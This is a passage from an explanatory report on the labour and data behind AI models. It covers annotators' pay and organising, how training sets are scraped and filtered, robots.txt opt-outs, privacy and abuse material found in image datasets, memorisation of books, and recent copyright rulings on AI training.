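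| A Venezuelan worker in Colombia | 5–25 cents a task | One worker's account, Dawn |

The pay in the top row is less secure than it looks, because a high hourly rate helps little if workers spend most of the month waiting for tasks. Outlier's recruitment campaigns promised up to $30 or $40 an hour, but the workers DiPLab interviewed made about €1,200 a month, which they could have earned in roughly one full working week at $35 an hour.

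Specialists are also replacing generalists in some places. *Business Insider* reported that in September 2025 xAI laid off about 500 general annotators and said it would expand its team of specialist "tutors" tenfold. A former generalist with the right degree might get one of the new jobs, but a worker hired for tasks such as drawing boxes around pedestrians in images probably won't.

AI-generated feedback reduces the demand for human raters more directly. A developer gives one model a set of written rules, has it choose the better answer in each of thousands of pairs, and trains another model on those choices. For mathematics and code, an automatic checker can mark the answers, as was done for Olmo 3. Software has also taken over part of image labelling. Annotators in sub-Saharan Africa used to trace every contour of an object by hand, according to Partnership on AI's *AI and Job Quality*.

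Automation could spare people the worst of the work, because a good filter leaves fewer violent passages for them to read. It also removes their income, and some of the displaced workers will have helped to build the filter. In the American survey, 52% of respondents thought they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36% thought they were training it to replace their own. GIZ doubts that the need for people will disappear, because they still have to validate synthetic data. If that is right, there will be fewer simple tasks and more checking of difficult cases, but the checkers may not earn more.

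### Are these jobs better than the alternatives?

Defenders of data work usually argue that it pays at least as well as the other jobs available and that people choose to do it. Scale AI says that its hourly rates match or exceed local minimum wages and that its contractors decide when and how much to work. Kenya's president has promised a million jobs in digital services, with outsourcing firms central to the plan. Some American respondents had strong reasons for wanting the work. A third reported a disability, and one GlobalLogic contractor had moved to online work after repeated bouts of COVID made a job on campus too risky. Data workers have at least agreed to sell their work, unlike writers whose work is used as training data without payment.

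A serious philosophical argument supports this defence. A company that never hires anyone in Nairobi does no wrong to the people there. If another company offers them jobs that they prefer to their other options, they are better off. It seems odd to condemn the company that gave them a little help more harshly than the one that gave none.

The standard reply is that a deal can be voluntary and good for both sides and still be unfair. If a boat owner offers to rescue a drowning swimmer in exchange for the swimmer's house, and the swimmer agrees, both are better off. Most people would still call the deal exploitation, because the owner has used the swimmer's desperation to take almost all of the benefit. The question is whether data work resembles the rescue or an ordinary low-paid job.

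Whether data labellers are paid fairly depends partly on how much the buyers could afford. Grand View Research, a consultancy, valued the data-labelling market at $3.8 billion in 2024. That is about 1% of what five technology companies invested in 2025, so doubling every payment in the industry would hardly affect the cost of AI. But suppliers compete for contracts, and a single supplier that raised wages could lose its contract, which would put its workers out of a job. According to Tighanimine and colleagues, Scale AI stopped operating in Kenya and Nigeria without warning or paying its workers. These risks are a good reason to think that one firm or country can't easily fix the problem alone, but they don't show that the present division of the money is fair.

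Workers also need to know what a job involves to choose it freely. Scale AI says it warns workers before they see sensitive content, lets them stop whenever they like and offers a support hotline. Workers suing the company in the United States say it exposed them to traumatising material without adequate safeguards. The free-choice defence fails for the African moderators whose contracts didn't describe the content, because nobody can accept a risk that the employer has concealed. The same applies to unpaid overtime at Sama and to work that a platform accepts but never pays for.

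Workers' freedom to leave matters less when they have few good alternatives. Staff at Sama who asked for higher pay or shorter hours said managers told them they could quit. One said managers reminded staff how many other people wanted the job. That demand is evidence that the job is better than the alternatives, but it also prevents workers from bargaining for more.

None of the studies described here compared data workers with similar people in other local jobs, so the claim about alternatives remains plausible but untested. Even if true, it is a much better defence of a low but honestly described wage than of hiding the nature of the content, unpaid hours or retaliation for complaints. Ending those practices would cost little compared with what AI companies spend, and wouldn't require agreement on a fair wage.

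### What workers and governments have tried

Public scoring has had mixed results. Sama raised its salaries and rewrote several policies because of Fairwork's assessments, but its score still fell. Fairwork has also launched a certificate that asks AI companies to write Fairwork's standards into their contracts with suppliers. This puts pressure on buyers, whose prices limit what suppliers can pay, but participation is voluntary.

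Workers have formed their own organisations. The Data Labelers Association in Nairobi had about 800 members in October 2025 and campaigns for better pay, mental-health care and looser NDAs. Content moderators have formed a union that spans several African countries. In Germany, workers at TikTok and at the contractors Majorel and Telus have set up works councils, which are elected bodies with legal rights to information and consultation. Moderators in Spain have gone on strike.

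A new network, Data Workers United, is trying to connect these efforts. *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte* (Dachwitz, 2026) reports that more than a hundred people joined its first online meeting in late November 2026. Two campaigning research groups, DAIR and Superrr, support the network, with money from the philanthropic network of eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar. Data Workers United plans training, help with labour disputes and a world congress in autumn 2027. An international network makes sense when clients can move work between countries, but this one has not won anything yet and depends on a donor.

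In the United States, workers are asking courts to treat them as employees. The Clarkson Law Firm filed a class action against Scale AI in California in December 2024 and another against a competitor, Surge AI, in May 2025. California law entitles employees, but not independent contractors, to a minimum wage, overtime pay and breaks. If the workers won, companies would find it much harder to defend leaving waiting time unpaid, but only for people working in California.

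The European Union has gone further with its Platform Work Directive, which member states had to write into national law by 2 December 2026. When a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law presumes that the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Only a human may decide to suspend an account. The directive also limits the data that platforms may collect about workers. This answers critics of the GDPR who, the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung notes, argue that individual privacy rights are too weak against an employer without collective rights.

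These rules could help Outlier's workers in Europe, but they would do little for Sama's staff, who are in Africa, are already employees, and complain of low wages, short contracts and fear of reprisals. A global standard might reach more of them. In June 2025 the annual conference of the International Labour Organization, the UN agency for labour standards, agreed to draft a binding convention on platform work and scheduled the final negotiations for June 2026. A convention binds only the countries that ratify it, so adoption alone would not change anyone's pay, and governments that compete for outsourcing contracts have a reason not to ratify.

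## Whose work and personal data are models trained on?

Developers train language models mostly on text from the public web. The people who wrote it were writing for human readers, and few of them heard that a developer had copied their work. Unlike data workers, most people whose novels, photographs, forum posts and résumés end up in training sets never agreed to contribute.

### How developers assemble a training set

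Model developers usually start with Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that has stored hundreds of billions of web pages since 2008. It collects them with a crawler, a program that visits a page, saves it and moves on to others. Filtered versions of this archive supplied over 80% of the training text for GPT-3 and Meta's Llama, according to *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025).

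Filtering removes duplicates, menus, text that software rates as poor, and some personal details such as addresses. For FineWeb-Edu, a popular educational dataset, a language model scored half a million snippets on a scale of 0 to 5, and the builders trained a program that needs less computing power to imitate its scores on hundreds of millions more. They kept snippets scoring at least 3, about a tenth of the text. Filters also make mistakes, and earlier research cited by Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that they remove a disproportionate amount of text by and about minorities.

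Besides web text, developers have used Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books, as well as archives licensed from publishers and users' conversations with chatbots. If a user asks a chatbot to read an article and the company trains on that conversation, the article may enter the training set even if the site blocks the company's training crawler.

Most developers disclose how much text they trained on but not what it was, as Kandpal and Raffel (2025) note in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*. Anthropic lists the categories of sources used for Claude 4, but a novelist can't tell from the list whether a particular book was included. Lawsuits have revealed more. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a judge found in 2025 that the company had downloaded over seven million pirated books.

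Outsiders can sometimes identify training data that a developer has not disclosed. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) found that DeepSeek V1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 could reproduce distinctive passages from books in Books3. It concluded that the developers had very likely trained on at least parts of those books, though perhaps using copies from a source other than Books3.

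### Consent, credit and payment

Complaints about training data often merge three separate wrongs: using work without permission, without credit, or without payment. A ghostwriter gives permission and receives payment but no credit. A scientist who publishes under a Creative Commons attribution licence gives permission in advance and requires credit but not payment. Someone whose passport scan is in a dataset has a complaint about consent alone, and naming them would make the harm worse.

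A developer can therefore correct one wrong without correcting the others. When Reddit licenses its archive to OpenAI, Reddit receives the money, while the users who wrote the posts get neither payment nor credit. Kandpal and Raffel point to text whose authors have already allowed reuse, or whose copyright has expired. Collections of such text now hold hundreds of billions to trillions of words, but they cover different subjects from the ordinary web, and developers are still learning how to build good models from them.

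### Websites that withdraw consent

Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to ask each crawler to visit only certain pages. OpenAI uses a crawler called GPTBot to collect training data, another for search and a third to fetch pages at a user's request. So owners can refuse training and still have their sites appear in AI search results.

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) traced how robots.txt files changed on 14,000 web domains behind three widely used training sets. Between April 2023 and April 2024, the share of text from sites that fully blocked at least one AI-related crawler rose from about 1% to 5–7%. Among the largest sources, it rose from under 3% to 20–33%. Terms of service were stricter, restricting crawling for 45% of the text in one of the sets, and they often contradicted the site's robots.txt.

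More recent counts show who objects:

| Sites | Share blocking GPTBot |
|---|---|
| News outlets rated high for factual reporting | 55.4% |
| All news outlets examined | 34.2% |
| The thousand most visited sites | 25.2% |
| The million most visited sites | 10.6% |
| Shopping sites | 4.0% |
| Start-ups selling software and financial services | 1.9% |

The last row comes from *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026), which covers the files of 569 companies, read in October 2026. The other rows are Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's figures for 2025. Mehri and colleagues, whose company measures clients' visibility in AI search, found that 82% of the start-ups didn't mention any AI crawler. A company that sells software wants people and chatbots to read its website, whereas a newspaper sells the text itself. But a missing rule is weak evidence of consent, because many owners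 have probably never considered whether to allow AI crawlers.

A robots.txt file is only a request, which crawlers can ignore. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite two 2025 studies in which the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed it. Kandpal and Raffel cite a 2024 news report that several AI companies were bypassing it. Probably the big named crawlers mostly comply and some others don't. Even perfect compliance would not protect pages that a crawler saved years ago.

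Blocking may also make training data worse. Only 3.7% of news outlets rated low for factual reporting block GPTBot, so a developer that respects every request loses far more good journalism than bad. In FineWeb, a large dataset of filtered web text, the share of text from highly rated outlets fell from 0.46% to 0.26% between the 2020 and 2025 releases. This doesn't prove that blocking caused the fall, and the share of text that passed the educational filter rose slightly over the years.

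### Personal documents and images of abuse

Image datasets are easier to audit because several are public. CommonPool, released in 2023, lists 12.8 billion images with captions. *DataComp* (2023), the paper that introduced CommonPool, says the dataset is "highly likely" to contain sensitive data. Its builders therefore filtered out sexual content and supplied a tool that blurs faces.

For *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), Hong, Hutson and colleagues downloaded a random 0.1% of CommonPool, used software to flag possible personal information and checked the flagged items by hand. They found credit card and passport numbers, and estimated from the sample that the full set has at least 136,000 images of résumés and at least 100 million real faces that the blurring tool misses. These are minimums, since the software misses some documents and works mainly in English. CommonPool's builders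 intended it for academic research, but its licence permits commercial use, and people have downloaded it and its smaller versions over two million times.

*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported that LAION-5B, an earlier dataset whose subsets trained Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Google's Imagen, included child sexual abuse material. The researchers identified hundreds of abuse images without viewing any by comparing digital fingerprints of the dataset's images with databases of known abuse images, according to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. This method can't detect abuse images missing from those databases. The identified images were a tiny fraction of the dataset's roughly 5.8 billion, but the researchers thought they probably helped models generate harmful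 pictures and reinforced the abuse of victims who appeared repeatedly, Fortune (2023) reports.

LAION, the non-profit that compiled the set, withdrew it that month and published a cleaned version in August 2024. The withdrawal did not affect copies that others had already made or models they had trained. Removing images at their source is also hard, because LAION distributed only links to pictures on other people's websites. When somebody found their medical records in LAION-5B and asked for their removal, one of its creators replied that the site hosting the images was responsible.

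That exchange shows why the right to opt out often helps little. A person has to discover that a dataset includes their picture, find each entry and ask whoever controls the dataset to remove it. Robots.txt doesn't help them, because only the site's owner can edit it. CommonPool draws on web snapshots from 2014 to 2022, before most sites had reason to block AI crawlers. Hong and colleagues also found that its download software ignored sites' current robots.txt files.

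Someone who posts a résumé to find a job has agreed to let employers read it, which is a narrower permission than letting anyone copy it for any purpose. Defenders of scraping reply that the material was already public. European privacy law generally protects personal data even when it is public, while California's exempts much of it.

### How much of a book does a model keep?

Authors who sue AI companies often say that a model stores copies of their books, while the companies say it holds only statistical patterns. Each description is accurate for some books. Researchers call it memorisation when training text remains encoded in the model, and extraction when someone gets the model to reproduce that text.

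Cooper and colleagues tested 14 models that anyone can download on 200 books. Passage by passage, they calculated how likely each model was to reproduce the exact wording. This table gives the share of two books that three of the models had at least a 1% chance of reproducing:

| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 0.3% |
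| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.3% |

Most models had memorised little or nothing of most books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost all of *Harry Potter* and George Orwell's *1984*. Both books are in Books3, a dataset used to train all three models. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3, so an average would hide how much it had memorised of these two books. The researchers suspected that models memorise more of popular books because other websites repeat their text, but nobody fully understands why a model memorises some passages and not others.

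They also tested books published after the Llama models' training. Apart from copyright notices and famous quotations, they found nothing that would count as memorised, so the high figures are very unlikely to result from lucky guesses. But the 200 books aren't representative of all books, because the team chose half of them deliberately, including popular titles and works by authors suing Meta.

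*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026), by one of the same researchers, disputes a paper claiming that altered commercial models could reproduce up to 85–90% of some books. That paper counted matches as short as five words, while the usual standard is about 37. Cooper also distinguishes memorisation and extraction from market substitution, in which someone uses a copy instead of buying the original. Buying a novel is probably easier than extracting it from a model in pieces.

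*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) reports more than a hundred pending lawsuits that allege generative AI infringes copyright. Lemley used to represent AI companies in some of these cases. The book studies suggest that most authors have a stronger complaint about the copying before training than about the finished model, which retains little of their text. The author of a very famous book may also have a complaint about the model itself.

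### Why credit is technically hard

Search engines and chatbots that search the web can credit a page because they retrieve it to answer a question. Crediting the documents a model was trained on is much harder, because each document slightly changes parameters that all the others also change, and the model uses those parameters for every answer.

In principle, a developer could measure a document's contribution to a model's answer by removing the document, retraining the model and seeing how the answer changed, but this would take a separate training run for every document. Influence functions are a mathematical shortcut that estimates how training on a document changed the model's parameters, and whether that change made a given answer more or less likely.

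In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether influence functions find the text that taught a model something. They trained small models with and without the sentences that supported a particular fact or grammatical pattern. When a model didn't learn the fact or pattern without those sentences, they knew which text had taught it and could check whether influence functions ranked that text near the top. For one grammatical pattern, up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences were the right kind. For facts, at most 35% were. In one model trained on Wikipedia, about two-thirds of the top sentences mentioned only half of the fact, such as Paris without France.

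Many facts had no clear source. On a multiple-choice test, the Wikipedia model correctly answered about 660 of the facts that its training text supported well. After the researchers removed the sentences linking the two halves of each of these facts, the retrained model got only 261 of them wrong. Some of the other correct answers may be good guesses, but a model can also infer a fact from related text.

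These models were trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of what Apertus used. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a study of larger models in which documents supporting a fact ranked among the top 500 in only 30–55% of cases. Influence functions can help a developer investigate a model's behaviour, but royalties based on them would often go to the wrong people, a risk the researchers raise. Even a perfect method would identify only a web page, and most pages have no machine-readable record of who wrote them.

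### What would the writing have cost?

Kandpal and Raffel estimated what it would cost to pay people to write the training sets of 64 language models from scratch. They assumed that a person writes 30 words a minute, with no time for thought or research, and earns $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. Even so, they put the cost of the text at 10 to 1,000 times the cost of training, and at 6,000 times for DeepSeek-V3, an outlier.

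The same method works for Apertus, with about 0.74 words per token and an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour:

- 15 trillion tokens × 0.74 = 11.1 trillion words
- 11.1 trillion words ÷ 1,800 words an hour = 6.2 billion hours
- 6.2 billion hours × $3.85 = about $24 billion for the text
- 4,096 chips × 90 days × 24 hours × $2 = about $18 million for the computing

The text would cost about 1,300 times as much as the computing. Real writing costs far more than assumed here. The method values the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at $85,560, but its 15th edition cost $32 million to produce.

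But the cost of writing something is a poor guide to what one user owes for it. A newspaper reader doesn't pay a reporter's whole salary, because many readers share the cost. If a hundred developers split the $24 billion equally, each would owe $240 million. Much of the text is also marketing copy or office documents, which employers have already paid people to write. The estimate establishes that developers depend on an enormous amount of labour they did not pay for, but not what a fair price would be.

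At these rates, a writer would earn $150 for a 70,000-word novel and $4 for a 2,000-word blog post. These payments would barely help writers, even though the total bill could bankrupt a small developer.

### Is training like reading?

The best-known defence of training models on people's work without paying them compares a model to a human reader. Kandpal and Raffel, who oppose the conclusion, give the example of a programmer who reads a blog post about the language Rust, makes an employer's software much faster and wins a promotion. Nobody thinks the programmer owes the blogger a share of the raise. Defenders argue that if people can learn from public text for free, companies should be able to train models on it for free too.

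One reply is about scale. A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about 250,000 years to read the text used to train Apertus. Scale can change an act's effects, even if it doesn't by itself make a permitted act wrong. Bloggers can teach a thousand programmers for free partly because some of those programmers will hire them, recommend the blog or write something useful in return. But a model trained on the blog can answer the same questions for millions of people who never learn that the blog exists.

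A model trained on a novelist's books can produce competing text at once for almost nothing. A fan who reads the same books can also become a competitor, and the novelist can't object if the fan writes a better novel, but the fan takes years over it and needs to earn a living too. Writers therefore have a reason to want protection from models that they don't need from each other. The strength of that reason depends on whether models replace human work in the market, which probably varies between stock photographs and literary fiction.

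Even if training is just like reading, that doesn't justify training on personal documents or books from pirate libraries. Human readers generally buy a book or borrow a copy that a library bought, and a student who downloads a pirated textbook can't excuse it by having learned from it. People also object to strangers reading their personal documents.

The defence is strongest when a model learns from openly published text without memorising it and the site's owner has not objected. It is much weaker when the owner has refused, because a human reader who ignored that refusal would also be doing something wrong.

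### Lost income and licensing deals

Evidence that AI has reduced creators' incomes is much weaker than evidence that developers used their work. None of these studies measures how many visitors publishers have lost or how many commissions illustrators have lost. News outlets block GPTBot far more often than shops do, which suggests that publishers expect losses. It does not show that they have had any, and some may be blocking crawlers to strengthen their position in negotiations.

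Training is only one possible cause of creators' losses. A newspaper loses visitors when a chatbot or search engine summarises today's article, whether or not anyone trained a model on it. Blocking the training crawler won't prevent that, and blocking the search crawler may remove the newspaper from search results. An illustrator, by contrast, may lose commissions because clients can generate pictures instead. Payment for past training would compensate the illustrator only once for a loss that may continue for years.

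Licensing deals let some publishers consent to the use of their work and be paid for it. The Atlantic, Vox Media, Reddit and Shutterstock have agreements with OpenAI, and Wiley and Thomson Reuters have also licensed material to AI developers. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the *Wall Street Journal*, *Washington Post*, *Le Monde* and several other newspapers allowed OpenAI's crawlers but blocked others, and they attribute this to such deals.

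These deals favour owners of large archives. A blogger has nobody to negotiate for them, and a reporter gains only if the employer passes on some of the money. The deals also favour rich developers. Kandpal and Raffel estimate that the full cost of the text would have exceeded a tenth of annual revenue at eight of the ten companies they examined, and the whole of annual revenue at three. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026) add in *The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* that expensive data would push communities with little text online towards synthetic substitutes.

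Kandpal and Raffel suggest that developers instead pay contributors royalties, a share of revenue as it comes in. This would spare small developers a huge bill at the start, but somebody would still have to divide the money. Attribution methods are too unreliable to divide it according to each work's influence on the model, and dividing it by length would pay very little. If developers put $1 billion into a fund for the 11.1 trillion words in the Apertus example, a 70,000-word novel would earn its author about $6.

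## What have courts and lawmakers decided about training data?

Neither the US Supreme Court nor the EU's Court of Justice has yet decided whether developers may train generative models on copyrighted work without permission. Lower courts have ruled on parts of the question, and their answers depend on the country, how the developer obtained the work and what the authors could prove.

Copyright lets the owner of a work control who copies it, but it protects only the wording or image, not the facts or ideas. Developers copy works when they build a training set, because they have to download and store each one before a model can learn from it. Courts therefore mostly ask whether a legal exception permits that copying. They also have to decide whether a model that can reproduce a work is itself a copy of it, and whether it matters that the developer got the work from a pirate site.

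### Fair use and the two California rulings

American law permits some copying without permission under a doctrine called fair use. Judges weigh four factors, which Reed Smith's *When standards become law, fair use kicks in* explains in plain terms:

- the purpose of the use, and whether it is "transformative", meaning that it does something new with the work
- the nature of the original, since creative works get more protection than factual ones
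- how much of the work the user copied
- the effect on the market for the original

No single factor decides a fair use case. For example, American courts let Google scan millions of whole books because the scans helped people search the books without replacing them.

In June 2025 two federal judges in California applied this test to language models within two days of each other. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued over books that Anthropic had used to train Claude. The company had downloaded pirated copies and had also bought and scanned millions of printed books. Judge William Alsup held that training on the books and scanning the purchased ones were fair use, but that keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not. The plaintiffs had not claimed that Claude reproduced their books for users, so Alsup did not rule on that.

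Anthropic then faced a trial over damages, which in American copyright law can run from $750 to $150,000 per work. About 482,000 works qualified for the class action:

- 482,000 × $750 = about $360 million
- 482,000 × $150,000 = about $72 billion

Anthropic settled a lawsuit over pirated books for $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,100 per work before legal fees. The court approved the settlement in July 2026, according to *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026). The company has to destroy the pirated files but not its models, and the settlement gives it no licence for future training. Only books registered on time with the US Copyright Office qualified, so many authors whose books were in the pirated library received nothing.

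In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors sued over Llama, arguing that it could repeat their text and that Meta had cost them licensing fees. Judge Vince Chhabria rejected the first argument because tests had extracted no more than 50 words of any of their books from the model. The result might have been different for J. K. Rowling, who was not a plaintiff, because one version of Llama has memorised almost all of the first *Harry Potter* book.

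Chhabria thought a third argument, market dilution, was much stronger. On this theory, a model harms authors by flooding the market with competing books, even if none copies a sentence. The US Copyright Office had endorsed the same idea a month earlier in a report, where it concluded that some training would be fair use and some would not. But the plaintiffs in *Kadrey* had barely raised the argument and offered no evidence for it, so Meta won. Chhabria stressed that the ruling did not make Meta's training lawful in general.

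| Question | *Bartz* (Alsup) | *Kadrey* (Chhabria) |
|---|---|---|
| Is training transformative? | Yes | Yes |
| Do lost fees for training licences count as market harm? | No | No |
| Does a flood of competing works count? | No | Yes, if the authors can prove it |
| Does a pirated source matter? | Yes, keeping the copies is a separate infringement | Less, because the purpose of the download was training |

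The judges ignored lost licensing fees to avoid a circular argument. Anyone who copies without paying deprives the owner of a fee, so if that loss always counted, the market factor would always favour the owner.

EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* presents each ruling as applying only to the evidence before the court, which would make the rulings compatible. Training can be fair use, but a developer may still lose because of where it got the books or because the authors prove harm to their sales. However, the judges disagree in principle about market dilution. Alsup likened the authors' complaint to objecting that teaching children to write may lead to competing books. Chhabria replied that teaching children to write does not let one person produce countless competing works with almost no effort. The dispute over whether training is like reading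 therefore now affects who wins in court. Anthropic's settlement removed the chance of an appeal in *Bartz* that might have resolved it.

### The first appeal and the *New York Times* case

The first American appeals court to rule on AI training considered a much simpler system than a generative model. Ross Intelligence had built a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from court opinions, which are free of copyright. A contractor wrote about 25,000 memos to train it, each containing a question and four to six passages graded from "great" to "irrelevant". The contractor based many of the questions on headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters adds to cases on its research service, Westlaw. Ross advertised its product as an alternative to Westlaw, and some law firms switched.

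The trial judge found that two fair-use factors favoured each side, according to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. Ross won on the nature of the work and the amount used, partly because its search results never showed a headnote. Thomson Reuters won on the purpose of the use and on its market effect, which the judge treated as the most important factor. The appeals court agreed with the trial judge on 29 September 2026. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross's use was not fair use, because Ross had used them for "a highly similar purpose" to compete directly with Thomson Reuters. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Ross had closed in 2021, blaming the cost of the lawsuit.

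Opinions differ on how far the ruling reaches. Madigan (2026), of the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, argues in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* that the court's reasoning threatens generative AI companies' fair use defences. The Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the court for giving the headnotes any protection, because there are only a limited number of ways to state a point of law. Mills reads the decision as ruling out fair use wherever a licensing market for training data exists or is emerging, which is much broader than the court's own statement of its holding.

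A narrow reading of the decision seems safer. Before the hearing, *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (Jahner, 2026) pointed out that Ross's system generated no text, that its source material was less creative than a novel, and that it competed directly with the company it had copied. The judges stressed that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. The decision also doesn't bind courts in California or New York, where many of the big cases are.

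The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. In early November 2026 the parties were waiting for the judge to decide whether fair use could be settled without a trial, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). The news publishers say the case covers 10.8 million works. If the court counted each work separately, the minimum damages of $750 per work would total $8.1 billion.

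OpenAI has published extracts from 20 briefs supporting its position, including one from the US government. It left out the opposing filings, so the list doesn't show how opinion divides. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, asked to file a brief supporting neither party. It argues that training ChatGPT's models was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably isn't.

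### The European exception and its opt-out

European law sets out in advance what people may copy, rather than leaving judges to weigh factors in each case. A 2019 EU directive permits copying for text and data mining, which it defines as automated analysis of digital text and data "in order to generate information", such as patterns and trends. The exception covers commercial use if the company has lawful access to the material and the owner has not opted out. For online material, the opt-out must be machine-readable. Legislators wrote the exception before ChatGPT existed, and people still disagree about whether it covers generative models.

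The first generative AI case to reach the Court of Justice, *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, may settle that argument. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, sued Google over its Gemini chatbot, alleging that it had trained its models on the publisher's articles and reproduced them in answers. The Court's adviser, Advocate General Szpunar (2026), delivered an opinion on 3 November. The opinion does not bind the judges, who had only begun their deliberations.

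Szpunar advised the Court not to answer the questions about training, because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on these articles. He nevertheless gave a provisional view that the exception generally permits training. *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes two limits. Developers may not take works from obviously illegal sources, such as pirate libraries, or get around technical barriers, and they must respect opt-outs. Szpunar accepted robots.txt as a valid opt-out. Even a sentence in a site's terms of service could be enough if current crawlers can reliably interpret it.

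This approach gives more weight to the source of a work than *Kadrey* does. Under Szpunar's reading, a developer who trained on books from a pirate library could not use the exception. A publisher that blocks crawlers would also have a legal right to opt out, whereas American law has no general opt-out from fair use.

Szpunar is stricter about answers based on articles that a chatbot retrieves from the web. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), a chatbot is allowed to report the facts in an article, but it may infringe the publisher's rights if it gets past a paywall or follows the article's wording so closely that the user no longer needs the original. The company running the chatbot is responsible if such copying is part of its business model or if it has not taken credible steps to prevent it.

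Whether an opt-out helps publishers depends on their bargaining power. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, counts 34 assumptions about markets in Szpunar's opinion and finds no source for 18 of them. The central assumption is that publishers can bargain with companies like Google, but no competition authority has found that they can. A small news site may be unable to use its right to refuse because it depends on Google for readers.

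### Is the model itself a copy?

In November 2025 courts in London and Munich gave opposite answers to this question within a week.

In the London case, Getty Images, which licenses photographs, accused Stability AI of training its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on millions of Getty's pictures. Getty dropped that claim during the trial because it could not show that any of the training took place in the UK. It argued instead that the finished model was an infringing copy that Stability AI had brought into the country. The High Court disagreed, because the model did not store Getty's pictures. Getty won only a small part of its case, over early versions that sometimes generated images with Getty's watermark. The judge later allowed Getty to appeal on whether the model is an infringing copy.

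In Munich, the music rights society GEMA sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. ChatGPT could recite large parts of them in response to simple requests, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). The court found that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics in a form users could extract, and held that this memorisation was itself a reproduction. The ruling limits the European exception, which may cover training only if the model does not memorise the works, according to De Bandt's *GEMA vs. OpenAI*. OpenAI appealed in December 2025, and *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the case as pending before a higher court in Munich.

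The two courts applied different laws to different evidence, and both may have been right about the facts, since models memorise some works and not others. Treating a model as a copy only of the works it has memorised would fit that evidence better than one answer for every work. But developers would find such a rule difficult to follow, because they often don't know what a model has memorised until someone extracts it, and they can't easily remove it afterwards. The Munich court put this burden on OpenAI anyway. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* suggests that developers could comply by filtering outputs, buying licences or retraining later versions.

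Getty's abandoned claim shows another weakness of national copyright law. If a country's law covers only copying within its borders, developers can train a model elsewhere and still sell it in that country. To prevent this, EU lawmakers wrote in the preamble to the AI Act that anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU should respect European opt-outs, wherever it was trained.

### What developers have to disclose

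An author can't enforce an opt-out, or even decide whether to sue, without knowing what a model was trained on. The AI Act therefore requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the duty with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

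Under the Commission's template, developers name large public datasets, describe licensed and user data in general terms, and list the websites that supplied the most text. For most companies, that list covers the top 10% of the domains they crawled, by amount of content. Szpunar points to these summaries when discussing how owners can check that developers respect their opt-outs. The summaries could help a national newspaper do that, but a blogger whose site falls outside the top 10% will not find it listed, and a novelist will learn at most that the developer used a certain collection of books.

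California has required a similar summary since January 2026, which must state whether the data contains copyrighted works or personal information. In Congress, the proposed TRAIN Act would let copyright owners use a subpoena to find out whether a developer had trained on their work. This would be more useful to individual authors than a general summary, though each would first need a good reason to suspect a particular company.

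A second bill, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would let people sue companies that train on their copyrighted work or personal data without consent. In the UK, the copyright exception for text and data mining covers only non-commercial research. The government proposed a European-style opt-out in 2024, but musicians and writers objected strongly, and in March 2026 the government said it no longer had a preferred option.

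### Training on personal data

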